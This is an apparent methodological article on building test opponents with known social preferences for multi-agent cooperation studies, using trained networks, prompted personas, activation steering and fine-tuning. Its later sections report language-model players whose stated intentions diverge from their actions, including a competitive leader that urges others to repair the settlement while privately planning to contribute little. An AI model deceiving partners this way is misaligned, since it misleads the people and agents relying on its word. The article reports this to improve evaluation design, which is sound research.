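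In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every best response was to defect. A selfish player scores higher by defecting against both constant cooperators and constant defectors, so an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. But six of Melting Pot's ten scenarios for this game use partners that respond to what the agent does, such as tit-for-tat players, and constant defection does badly against them. Teaching or testing reciprocity therefore requires some opponents that respond to their partner's moves, not just a wide range of angles.

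Each score below is an average over scenarios, with 0 for the worst agent in a scenario and 1 for the best. The last column is for agents trained directly on each test.

| Game | Trained with varied opponents | Trained with selfish opponents | Trained on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 1.000 |
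| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.900 |

Training with varied opponents raised scores slightly in the Stag Hunt and lowered them in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Madhushani and colleagues have an explanation for the result in Chicken. Most of the test partners lean towards defection, and some cooperate about 40% of the time. Against partners that cooperate that often, cooperating earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2.0. The agents trained with varied opponents defected too often, perhaps because their training partners had mostly been clear cooperators or defectors.

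### How many seeds to train

Three seeds are enough to show a large difference in behaviour, such as one group of agents adjusting to its partners while another doesn't, but too few to support the small differences in the table of scores. Assuming scores vary equally from run to run in both groups, the 0.020 lead in the Stag Hunt would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation across runs were below about 0.009. The table doesn't report standard deviations.

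The Prisoner's Dilemma results are a reason to doubt that the variation was so small. All the best-response agents there defected against all partners, yet their scores differ by 0.039, almost twice the lead in the Stag Hunt. Madhushani and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it. Whatever caused this difference could also have produced the Stag Hunt result.

The next table shows how much using more seeds would help. The middle column gives half the width of a 95% confidence interval for an average, in units of the standard deviation between runs. The last column gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible if every run succeeds.

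| Seeds | Interval either side of the average | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 45% |
| 8 | 0.84 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 26% |

Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, and going from five to ten doesn't quite halve it again. Using eight seems reasonable for a claim about what an angle does in general. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their settings on three seeds, then trained from scratch on eight new ones with the same settings, so a lucky tuning run couldn't inflate the result.

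An evaluator who only needs a working opponent can use fewer seeds, because one good policy is enough and extra seeds only provide more candidates for the acceptance check. But if the final test has a single opponent per angle, a focal agent that does badly with "the 60° opponent" may be reacting to a quirk of that training run. Several accepted opponents per angle, each from a different seed, would show whether the result depends on the angle.

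### Training an opponent to reciprocate

Fixed angles tend to produce unconditional opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Baker's random, partly hidden reward weights, described earlier, can produce conditional ones. This method, called randomized uncertain social preferences, divides the agents into random groups in each episode and shares rewards only within a group. Each agent observes the weights with its own level of error and also observes that level, so one agent may have fairly accurate information about who values whose rewards while its partner has very little.

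An agent that doesn't know whether its partner is friendly has to find out from the partner's moves. This gives it a reason to watch and respond that it wouldn't have if it knew the weights exactly. After training, Baker set every agent's weights to purely selfish, removed the errors, and had the agents play the ordinary repeated game. Each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and its partner lost 2.

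Agents trained on ordinary selfish rewards ended up always defecting against each other. Agents trained with the random, partly hidden weights cooperated with each other and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker reports averages over ten runs. In one comparison, a policy counts as reciprocal if it defects even one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. Tit-for-tat would defect nine more times over ten rounds, so the label includes some fairly weak reciprocity.

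Further experiments support the idea that unequal information matters. When both agents saw the same weights with the same errors, they settled on mutual defection and never learned reciprocity. When the errors differed but were equally large for both, the agents learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Replacing each agent with a randomly chosen earlier version of itself 10% of the time also helped, as it gave the agents more varied partners.

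When three agents took turns playing and watching, some learned to judge a partner they had never played by how it had treated others. Learning to use reputation was harder. In one test, an agent built up a cooperative record with a partner and later had to choose between trusting that partner and trusting a known defector. It favoured the cooperative partner by up to 60% in some runs, but its choices were far from perfect. Baker also trained three agents in a survival game with only enough food for two. A single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had learned to exclude it. An evaluator could replace the excluded agent with the focal agent to see how it copes with a coalition.

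These opponents are hard to label because their assigned weights during the test are selfish (equivalent to 0°), yet they play very differently from a constant defector. Their cooperation does not justify calling them prosocial. An accurate label would give both the selfish weights and the cooperation rates against an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector.

Training against varied partners can have a similar effect without random preferences. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which take in the history of an episode, against a diverse set of players. The models learned to identify the kind of partner they faced and respond to it within the episode, which led to cooperation. Such an opponent keeps adapting during play even when its weights are frozen.

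### One network for every angle

Training a separate network for each angle takes a lot of compute, and each network has its own quirks. A tunable agent avoids this by taking its preference as an input alongside its view of the game. The evaluator draws a new preference at the start of each training episode and rewards the agent according to it. After training, the evaluator can change the opponent's behaviour by changing that input.

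O’Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried this in Wolfpack, a game in which two predators chase a prey across a 16 × 16 grid. They trained each predator for 80,000 episodes with five weightings of catching the prey alone against catching it with the other predator nearby. Over 250 test episodes per setting, the share of joint captures rose steadily with the weight given to them, including at weights the agents had never trained with. The share also rose with this weight when the researchers added a third predator, although training had involved only two.

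The tunable agents caught the prey slightly less often than agents trained for a single preference, which seems acceptable given that one network can play every type. The experiment is limited for this use because the agents' preference was for a kind of capture and didn't take the other predator's reward into account. To build an SVO opponent, the evaluator would weight the agent's own payoff by cos θ and its partner's by sin θ, and give the network θ as an input. The new agent would need an acceptance check at every angle the test uses, particularly near thresholds, where a small change in θ should produce a large change in play.

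In Wolfpack, O'Callaghan and Mannion also found that pairs of fixed cooperative agents did unexpectedly badly when both ran the same network. The two often stepped onto the same square, where each could see only one predator. They then received the same input and made the same moves, so they stayed together until the episode ended. With no partner in sight, neither had an incentive to approach the prey. Pairing agents from different seeds solved the problem. An evaluator who had not watched the episodes might have mistaken the low score for unwillingness to cooperate.

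### When the opponent can't see the other's reward

All these methods need the other players' rewards during training. These are easy to get in a simulator the evaluator controls, but a focal agent from another company may not come with a reward the evaluator can read. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. The agent then applies that prediction to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates go into an ordinary social preference, such as SVO or inequity aversion.

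The method worked well in Escape Room, where three of five agents must pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each. The best possible total is 17, and selfish agents earn 0. Both benevolent and inequity-averse agents reached the best total without seeing anyone else's reward, but SVO agents that used the estimates in their reward reached only about half of it. The researchers attributed this to a social weight that was too weak, although it had happened to be enough in the tuning runs. In Clean Up, agents with estimated rewards produced about as much as agents with true ones. In Commons Harvest, they produced much less, partly because the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward predictor learned.

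Estimated rewards also change what an angle means. Mohamed and colleagues had two of the five agents in Clean Up value an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that values apples at 1 would count its partner's apple as 1 too, even if the partner values it at 2. A 45° opponent trained on such estimates therefore weighs both players equally only by its own valuation of apples. It makes sense to use the true rewards if the evaluator can get them.

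### Separating preference from skill

Opponents trained on different rewards may differ in skill as well as preference, as in Melting Pot's cooking games. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports the same problem in Coins, a game for two players of different colours. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents at 0° quickly learned to pick up every coin, which left the pair with a combined score of about zero. Agents at 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

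An agent may collect fewer coins because of its preferences rather than a lack of skill. Under a linear reward, any agent above 26.6° should refuse a coin that gives it 1 and takes 2 from its partner, so a perfectly skilled 45° agent would pass up many of the coins a selfish one takes. A fairer test of skill would use only coins of the agent's own colour, which agents at both angles want, and measure how quickly each collects them. In other environments, the evaluator can likewise compare opponents on a task where they would all prefer the same action.

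This problem also occurs, less obviously, in the games with green and red resources. Each player starts an encounter with one resource of each colour, so a cooperator that collects two green ones before the beam hits cooperates with probability 75%, and one that collects eight cooperates with probability 90%. A slow cooperator would therefore look less generous than a fast one even if both had the same preference.

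Madhushani and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent's skill can matter more than its preference. In the mushroom game, adding earlier, less capable versions of the same opponents to training raised the agents' score from 0.619 to 0.764 with the varied opponents and from 0.612 to 0.846 with the selfish ones. Without the earlier versions, changing the opponents' preferences changed the score by only 0.007. The effect depends on the game, since adding the earlier versions slightly lowered the scores in the Stag Hunt and Chicken. All of these results come from three seeds.

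McKee, Bai and Fiske addressed this by varying skill and preference independently. They made a second version of the 0° (selfish) and 45° (generous) agents with a "trembling hand", which replaced half of each agent's chosen actions with others. In their first study, 101 people played with all four agents. People rated the 45° agents as warmer and those without the trembling hand as more competent. They preferred both 45° agents to both 0° agents, but of the two 0° agents they preferred the one with the trembling hand, probably because it was worse at taking their coins. Comparing only a skilled selfish agent with a clumsy generous one would not have revealed this preference.

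The trembling hand is an imperfect control for skill because it also changes how the preference appears. When more of their actions were replaced, the 45° agents became worse at avoiding their partner's coins and accidentally did more harm. An evaluator who uses this method should measure the angle at each level of skill, with a choice model that allows for mistakes.

The evaluator can also match the opponents' skill. One way is to save copies at intervals during training and pick, for each angle, the copy that scores closest to a common level on the shared task. Another is to train one competent selfish player and then raise its angle step by step, so that all the opponents have the same early training. A tunable network goes further and uses the same weights at every angle, though it may still play better at some angles than at others.

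### Freezing and checking

If opponents keep learning during a test, later focal agents face different opponents from earlier ones. Suppose a selfish opponent has learned to hunt stag, and the first focal agent it meets is wary and keeps hunting hare. The opponent will gradually learn to hunt hare too. The second focal agent then meets a partner that looks unwilling to cooperate from the start, even though the opponent's reward and its assigned angle of 0° haven't changed.

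Freezing the network prevents this. The evaluator should also clear the opponent's memory between episodes, since many of these networks carry information between steps and can adapt to a partner without further training. If the evaluator wants opponents that learn, for instance to test whether a focal agent can teach a selfish partner to cooperate, every focal agent should start with the same saved copy and play it for the same number of episodes. Measuring the opponent's social preferences again afterwards shows how much they have changed.

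The final check should include partners the opponent never trained with. These could be scripted players that always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat, plus a few opponents trained from other seeds. If a 60° opponent cooperates with its training partners but not with an equally cooperative new partner, it has probably learned behavior that depends on the partners it trained with. The evaluator can retrain it with more varied partners or leave it out of the test.

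## Opponents made from language models

Some games, such as the negotiations in the Concordia contest, require players to hold a conversation, which neither a written rule nor a network trained on Clean Up can do. A language model can converse without any training on the game, but it doesn't come with a known social preference, so the evaluator has to supply one.

The evaluator can describe the preference in the prompt, steer the model by changing its internal activations as it writes, or fine-tune it (train it further) on a reward that counts the partner's payoff. Prompting works with any model, including those that companies offer only through their servers. Steering requires direct access to the model's internals, so in practice it is mostly limited to models with published weights.

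### Slider answers as a persona

Saponara and colleagues tested prompting on eight models: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. They gave each model real people's slider answers, asked for its choices in the Centipede Game, and compared those choices with how the same people had played.

In this game, two players take turns choosing to take most of a growing pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with every pass. A player who takes gets 75% of the pot, the other gets 25%, and the game ends. If player B passes at turn 6, the last turn, both get nothing in the "zero-end" version and half the pot each in the "fair-end" version. Selfish players who reason backwards take at turn 1 in both versions. B would take at turn 6, so A should take at turn 5, and so on back to the start.

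A more generous player should pass for longer. Suppose A passes at turn 1 and B takes at turn 2. Compared with taking at turn 1, A loses 10 (20 instead of 30) and B gains 50 (60 instead of 10). Under the linear reward, passing is better for A if its angle is above 11.3°. The table gives the corresponding threshold for each turn, assuming that the partner will take at the next one.

| Turn | Player | Taking gives (player, partner) | Linear opponent passes above |
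|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 11.3° |
| 2 | B | 60, 20 | 23.2° |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 29.1° |
| 4 | B | 120, 40 | 32.5° |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 34.7° |

At turn 6 of the zero-end version, passing lowers B's payoff by 180 and A's by 60, so only an extremely hostile opponent, below about −72°, would pass. If two linear opponents have the same angle and both know it, the game ends at the first turn whose threshold is above that angle. Two players at 20° stop at turn 2, two at 30° stop at turn 4, and two at 45° reach turn 6. The Centipede Game is therefore good for telling apart angles between 11° and 35°, but not for telling 45° from 60°.

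The human data came from 164 people who played the zero-end version and 162 who played the fair-end version. Together they gave 56 different sets of slider answers. For each set, the prompt listed every option in the six slider questions, the person's choices, the resulting angle and the matching label, with an instruction to act accordingly. The researchers asked the model to choose as a participant in half the prompts and to predict what the participant would choose in the other half. They recorded the model's probability of taking at each turn and averaged it over the 56 sets, giving more weight to common ones.

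Without a persona, the models played very differently from one another. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller Qwen and Gemma took at almost every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from turn 3 onwards. Most models played much the same way in both versions, although the different endings affected how people played.

Adding the personas brought the models closer to people. Error is the average gap between a model's probability of taking and the human probability. The mean error across models fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end version and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end version. The average reduction per model was 25% and 36%, respectively.

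Even so, in the zero-end version, only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini matched people better than an agent that flipped a coin at every turn. In the fair-end version, five of the eight models did. The coin is hard to beat because its error can never exceed 0.5, whereas a model that is certain to take can be wrong by nearly 1. Still, a model that matches people less closely than a coin does is a poor simulation of human players, and pasting slider answers into most of these models won't give an evaluator opponents that play like the general public.

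The results are more useful to an evaluator who only needs opponents that differ in a known direction. When the researchers pooled the models and fitted a curve for each turn, the probability of taking fell as the angle rose at every turn except the last turn of the zero-end version. On that turn, the probability stayed above 80% and rose slightly with the angle, as it should, because passing then hurts both players. The models were also generally more likely to take at later turns, consistent with the rising thresholds.

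These curves can't show how finely the angle can be set. The prompt included the choices, the number and the label, and the models may have responded mostly to the label. Personas at 25° and 50° are both "prosocial", but if each expects its partner to take at turn 4, the first should take at turn 3 and the second should pass. If a model plays both the same way, its persona has four settings instead of a continuous scale.

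GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen each had an overall success rate below 23% on a quiz about the rules. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the fair-end version, with an error of about 0.1. Its averages may be right for reasons that have little to do with understanding the game, so a model that matches human data still needs to be quizzed on the rules.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider measure with no persona. The models' scores had no detectable relationship with how they played by default. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when choosing for itself and as prosocial when predicting a participant's choice. Reversing the order of the options shifted several models' scores, in different directions. It is therefore safer for an evaluator to assign a persona and measure how the model plays with it than to pick a model because it scored as prosocial.

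### Personas in group games

In a group game, the prompt contains both the persona and a long description of the rules, and the two can conflict. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, play Port of Mars. The players live in a Martian settlement whose health falls by 25 points each round. Each player has 10 coins a round to spend on repairs or its own goals, and nobody wins if the settlement's health reaches zero.

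The prompts explained SVO and assigned each player an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°. The −15° player spent about 3 coins a round on repairs and finished with an average of 10 points, while the 60° player spent about 7 and finished with an average of 4. Players could sometimes claim "dirty" cards, which earn points but damage the settlement. The −15° player claimed 60% of those available to it and the 60° player claimed 20%, but the rate did not fall steadily across the angles in between.

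These players may have been less generous than their angles imply, because every prompt also told them to earn "more points than the other players", a competitive goal that conflicted with the 60° player's persona. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by describing the payoffs neutrally and letting the persona determine the goal. The planning meetings would also need to change, because the model wrote each one in a single call that included all five personas. In a test with a focal agent, each opponent needs its own call, which should include only what a player in its position would know.

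Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, gave SVO personas to the leaders of groups that harvest a shared resource. In a group of eight with a full stock and average regrowth, each agent can take 6.25 units a cycle without running the resource down. With GPT-4o instructed to be truthful, prosocial leaders took 4.7 units a cycle and competitive leaders took 11.5 when four types of leader competed for election. As sole, unelected leaders, prosocial leaders took 4.9 units and competitive leaders took 34.7.

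Part of that jump comes from how the average is calculated. Groups with a competitive sole leader usually collapsed after one cycle, so their average mostly reflects a single harvest from a full stock, while the elected groups lasted about four cycles and often had less to take. The jump could also be a sensible response to different group members. Either way, "the competitive persona takes 11 units" would describe this opponent poorly, and the evaluator would have to measure it again in each group. It would also be better to fix the angle, because the researchers drew each one at random from its category, so one competitive leader could be at −13° and the next at −45°.

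Some models hardly respond to a persona. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* gave 20 personas to each of four small open models, which played 15 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini. The personas included a forgiving woman who still trusts after clients cheated her, a charming man who cares only about profit and another who retaliates if betrayed. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most sessions. Some of this cooperation could fit the personas, since the partner rarely gave the vengeful one cause to retaliate and even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate in a repeated game. But an evaluator who gave these two models all 20 personas would still get opponents that behave nearly the same.

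### Adding a direction to the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. Adding that direction, called a steering vector, to the activations during generation pushes the output towards the trait without changing the prompt.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They wrote prompts from 50 moral dilemmas about matters like giving to charity or helping a colleague, and gave the model each dilemma with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. This produced 250 pairs of responses. A second model rated how altruistic each response was, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored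 less. They then averaged the activations over each response, subtracted the unaltruistic average from the altruistic one in each pair, and took the mean of these differences. The altruism vector is the result for layer 20 of the model's 28 layers.

To steer the model, they multiplied the vector by an adjustable strength and added it to layer 20. They tested it in the Dictator Game, where one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a strength of 3. At higher strengths the text began to deteriorate, showing grandiose language, conclusions that didn't match the reasoning and occasional switches between English and Chinese.

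Neither amount translates into an SVO angle. Giving away a dollar costs the player what the partner gains, so a linear opponent gives nothing below 45° and everything above it. An average of $55 could come from a noisy preference for equality or from a mixture of very generous and very selfish responses. It would help to vary how much the partner receives for each dollar given. If the partner receives $4, a linear opponent gives above 14.0°, and if the partner receives only 25 cents, it gives above 76.0°. An evaluator could find the steering strength at which the model starts to give at each rate and match that strength to the corresponding angle. The match would hold only for that model and vector, so the evaluator would have to repeat the procedure for every other combination.

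Sun and Zhang also made a separate vector for what the model expects of others. It changed the model's predictions of other players' generosity more than the altruism vector did. An evaluator might therefore be able to adjust an opponent's beliefs and preferences separately, which could be useful in games like the Stag Hunt, where the opponent's move depends on both. The vectors overlap, though, so adjusting one may also affect the other.

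### Finding the features behind generosity

A steering vector made from average differences can also pick up other differences between the two sets of responses, such as tone. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for more specific parts of the activations. These networks break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable idea.

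Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B two Dictator Game prompts that differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% of the money with the generous prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one. With neither word, it gave away 46.4%, so "generous" had almost no effect. The researchers then looked for features that differed between the two prompts and kept those that differed in the same direction across eight reworded pairs. Of these, they selected the 2,048 with the largest differences.

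To find out whether the features affect giving, they ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt, and then did the reverse. A subset of 655 features produced nearly the whole effect. Within that subset, replacing the features most associated with multi-step reasoning problems cut giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing those associated with quick judgements, such as judgements about sentiment or stereotypes, cut it by 1.0.

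Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into a steering vector and tried it in other games. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some. The unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering away lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, which suggests that it doesn't raise or lower every number the model gives.

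### A reversed altruist is not a competitor

Subtracting the altruism vector to make a hostile opponent worked poorly in Sun and Zhang's experiments. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers rose again in both the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game (where the partner can reject the split and leave both with nothing). The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions in the activations.

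Zhang and colleagues had more success with negative steering, perhaps in part because their model started near an even split, which left more room to reduce its giving. But they contrasted generosity with selfishness, so their negative direction points to selfishness. A selfish player and a hostile one both give nothing in the Dictator Game, so the game can't be used to distinguish them.

The Ultimatum Game can distinguish selfish responders from competitive ones. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, while a competitive one, such as a linear opponent at −45°, rejects anything below half because accepting would benefit the proposer more than itself. When Zhang and colleagues steered the model away from generosity, the smallest offer it would accept went down, as expected of a more selfish responder. A more competitive responder would have required a larger offer.

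An evaluator who wants a competitive opponent therefore has to build it separately. They could make a vector from the difference between responses that try to beat the partner and responses that are merely selfish. To check the vector, they should let the model give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's. For example, the slider offers a choice between 100 for the model and 50 for its partner, or 85 and 15. A persona built only from slider answers would work poorly here, because those answers can't distinguish mild from severe hostility.

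### Whether steering is finer than prompting

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and steering on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. One task shows the difference clearly, although it didn't involve social preferences. The model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a prize. By default, it switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125. Describing the model in the prompt as "barely" risk-taking changed nothing, but describing it as "slightly" risk-taking made it gamble for a prize of 20 to 25, less than the sure amount.

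Steering gave more gradual results. Boosting two features related to risk moved the switching point to around 65 to 75 tokens, depending on the strength of the boost. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's choice from its activations, and used its learned direction as a steering vector. By searching for the right strength, they could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

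Prompting did better in the Ultimatum Game. The researchers put six worked examples in the prompt and varied how many showed an offer being accepted. This moved the smallest offer the model would accept between roughly 10 and 40 tokens out of 100. An evaluator without access to a model's internals can still get fairly fine control this way.

Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism, which is hard to justify because a wholly selfish player would accept it too. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues' model became less altruistic when steered towards generosity, because it held out for better offers. The acceptance threshold makes more sense as a measure of envy. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with envy α accepts offers above 100α / (1 + 2α), so thresholds of 10 and 40 correspond to α values of about 0.13 and 2. An evaluator could use the same worked examples to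 build a set of increasingly envious opponents, provided they don't label the least envious one altruistic.

### Fine-tuning on a social reward

The third method trains the model itself on the game with reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues trained their Trust-and-Split agents this way. The cooperative agents in effect had a linear reward at 45°, and the greedy agents had one at 0°.

The evaluator can put any angle into the reward, but each one normally needs its own training run, and whether the angle affects how the agent plays depends on the game. The published averages give a rough guide. Against a greedy partner, an agent that cooperated instead of being greedy lost 10 points and its partner gained 23.1, so cooperating is worthwhile at angles above 23.4°. Against a cooperative partner, the agent lost 0.7 points and its partner gained 32.4, which lowers the threshold to about 1°.

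If these were the only two policies available, Trust-and-Split would work like a Stag Hunt for opponents between 1° and 23°, which should match their partner's choice. Opponents above 23° should cooperate with everyone. Fine-tuning at both 45° and 60° would therefore be redundant, and the most informative addition to the existing pair would be an opponent at around 12°. The boundaries are approximate because the averages varied between runs.

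By the same calculation, the cooperative agents' losses to greedy partners are consistent with their reward and need not mean that training failed. A 45° opponent prefers the higher total for the pair, which is 68.1 when a greedy partner exploits it and 55 when both agents are greedy. An evaluator who wants a cooperative opponent that defends itself has to use a different reward or training method, such as Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues also tried.

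A fine-tuned opponent can fail in the same ways as any other trained agent, for example by learning habits that work in only one game. Its advantage over a persona is that its reward depends on what it does, so it can't increase that reward just by sounding generous.

### When words and choices part

Models steered or prompted to be kind often sound kinder than they act. In Sun and Zhang's Apology Game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. When Sun and Zhang raised the strength of the altruism vector from 0 to 5, the altruism rating of the model's responses tripled, but the payment rose by only half.

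With a vector for forgiveness, the model's explanations and behaviour diverged more sharply. In a Trust Game where the partner had already betrayed the model, stronger steering led the rater to score its responses as more forgiving, yet the model sent less money, so an evaluator who read only the explanations would have ranked these opponents in the wrong order. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around $30 as a careful first gesture. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point out how much it might gain by investing.

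Sometimes an opponent's preference gives it a reason to say one thing and do another. In Port of Mars, Slumbers and colleagues quote a competitive (−15°) player who, as leader, told the others that the settlement's health came first, then privately planned to contribute very little. A competitive player benefits when others contribute to repairs, so it has reason to urge them to. The model in the Apology Game had no such reason, since it had nothing to gain by sounding sorrier than it was.

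In both cases the evaluator should work out the opponent's preference from its actions. If the test involves conversation, honesty is a separate setting, and it can affect what the opponent does as well as what it says. Faulkner and colleagues ran their groups once with prompts that encouraged honesty and once with prompts that allowed deception. In one type of group, competitive GPT-4o leaders took 11.1 units a cycle with the honesty prompts and 23.6 when deception was allowed. In another type, they took slightly less when deception was allowed. It is hard to say how much of this is noise, because there were ten runs of each and some groups collapsed early, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that an instruction about honesty leaves the harvest unchanged.

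### Building one

For most tests, a prompted persona is the easiest opponent to try first. The evaluator should begin by quizzing the model on the rules, using the exact wording that will appear in the test and including questions about payoffs, such as what each player gets if B takes at turn 4. A model that fails the quiz can't serve as an opponent with a known preference.

A persona that gives only a numerical angle is easy to vary but may mean little to the model, so it helps to add a plain description of the trade-off. For example, "you would give up 1 point if it gave the other player at least 3" corresponds to an angle of about 18°. The prompt should also fix what the opponent believes about its partner, and it must not tell players elsewhere to win or to work together.

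The evaluator then checks how behaviour changes as the angle rises (the dose–response relationship). In the Centipede Game, the angles could be −30°, 0°, 17°, 26°, 31° and 45°, with every persona expecting its partner to take at the next turn. At −30° and 0°, the opponent should take at turn 1. At the other angles, it should first take at turns 2, 3, 4 and 6 respectively of the zero-end version. Because the Centipede Game doesn't distinguish the two lowest angles, they need a separate choice in which the opponent can give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's. If behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other between neighbouring angles when it shouldn't, the evaluator can add worked examples to the prompt or switch to steering. If behaviour hardly changes, as with phi4, the simplest remedy is to use a different model.

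A program should score these checks from the moves alone. The evaluator can keep any explanations the model gives to help diagnose a failed check, but an opponent that makes the wrong move should still fail, however persuasive its explanation. The evaluator should also repeat the checks with the options reordered and the game reworded, since a persona that passes with only one phrasing isn't ready for use.

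Finally, the evaluator should record the exact model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings, and keep them fixed throughout the test. A persona tuned on GPT-5.1 might behave quite differently on GPT-5.4, since the two models play so differently without a persona. Using a saved copy of an open model avoids this problem. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the evaluator should rerun the acceptance check before each round of testing and rebuild the opponent if it no longer passes.

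## When an agent's apparent preference changes with context

An agent that shares with a generous partner and takes from a greedy one has no single measured angle. Suppose its choices fit 45° over ten episodes with the generous partner and 0° over ten with the greedy one. Pooling all twenty episodes would give roughly 20°, which describes neither set of choices. A test opponent may therefore pass its acceptance check with one partner and fail it with another, and a focal agent may look prosocial or selfish depending on its partner.

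### Three explanations and a way to separate them

An agent's behavior may change with context because its beliefs change, even if its preference is fixed. A wholly selfish agent may hunt stag in a Stag Hunt only with a partner it trusts to do the same, or cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only with a partner it expects to reciprocate.

Alternatively, the preference itself may depend on the partner or the history of play. The opponent with a misbehaviour term described earlier had an angle of about 39° towards a partner in good standing and 10° towards one that had just defected. It would give less to a defector even if the defector had no moves left.

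The agent may also have no stable preference. Its choices may follow incidental features of the task, such as the layout of a prompt. An apparent difference in how it treats two partners could then result from the wording the evaluator used to describe them.

An evaluator can separate these explanations by changing what the agent knows about its partner while keeping the payoffs fixed. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the evaluator tells the agent that its partner has already cooperated and that the two will never meet again, so the agent doesn't have to predict what its partner will do. In half the trials, the evaluator adds that the partner shared with earlier players, and in the other half that it cheated them. An agent with a fixed preference makes the same choice in both cases. The agent that moves between 39° and 10° cooperates with the sharer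 and defects against the cheat, because cooperating with a partner who has cooperated requires an angle above 33.7°. The evaluator then repeats the trials with the same facts in different words.

| What changes | Fixed preference | Preference depends on partner | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's record, with its move already known | Same choice | Choice can change | Unpredictable |
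| The move the agent expects from its partner | Choice can change | Choice can change | Unpredictable |
| Wording or layout of the same facts | Same choice | Same choice | Choice can change |

The partner's record should come from games with other players, because a partner that has cheated this agent is also ahead of it on points, and an envious agent might defect for that reason alone. However, an agent that punishes only those who cheated it personally would then appear to have unconditional preferences. In a second version of the experiment, the partner could cheat the agent, and the experimenter could then raise the agent's score to match the partner's.

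### Para-SVO

Zuckerman and colleagues faced this problem with student-written agents, many of which kept track of their partners over a long series of games. They therefore measured each agent's para-SVO, the angle it shows after a given number of rounds with a given partner.

To measure an agent's apparent preference after 10 rounds, the evaluator has the agent play 10 games with random payoffs against the chosen partner. The 11th game is one of the ring measure's questions, converted into the two-player form shown earlier, and it looks like any other game to the agent. The evaluator repeats the whole procedure for each of the other ring questions, then calculates the angle from only the 11th-game answers.

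An agent's para-SVO can change even when its goal stays the same. Zuckerman and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants both players to finish with equal totals. If its partner is selfish and ignores its moves, the agent falls behind, and after a while its best way to level the totals is to maximise its own payoff. Its para-SVO then moves from 45° towards 0°.

Strategy also affects the measure, because the students' agents didn't know when the series would end. A selfish agent that expected its partner to reciprocate would have a reason to pick the generous option. A para-SVO that rises with friendlier partners could therefore reflect either a changing preference or a selfish agent's strategy of rewarding partners to keep them cooperating.

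### Designers and their agents

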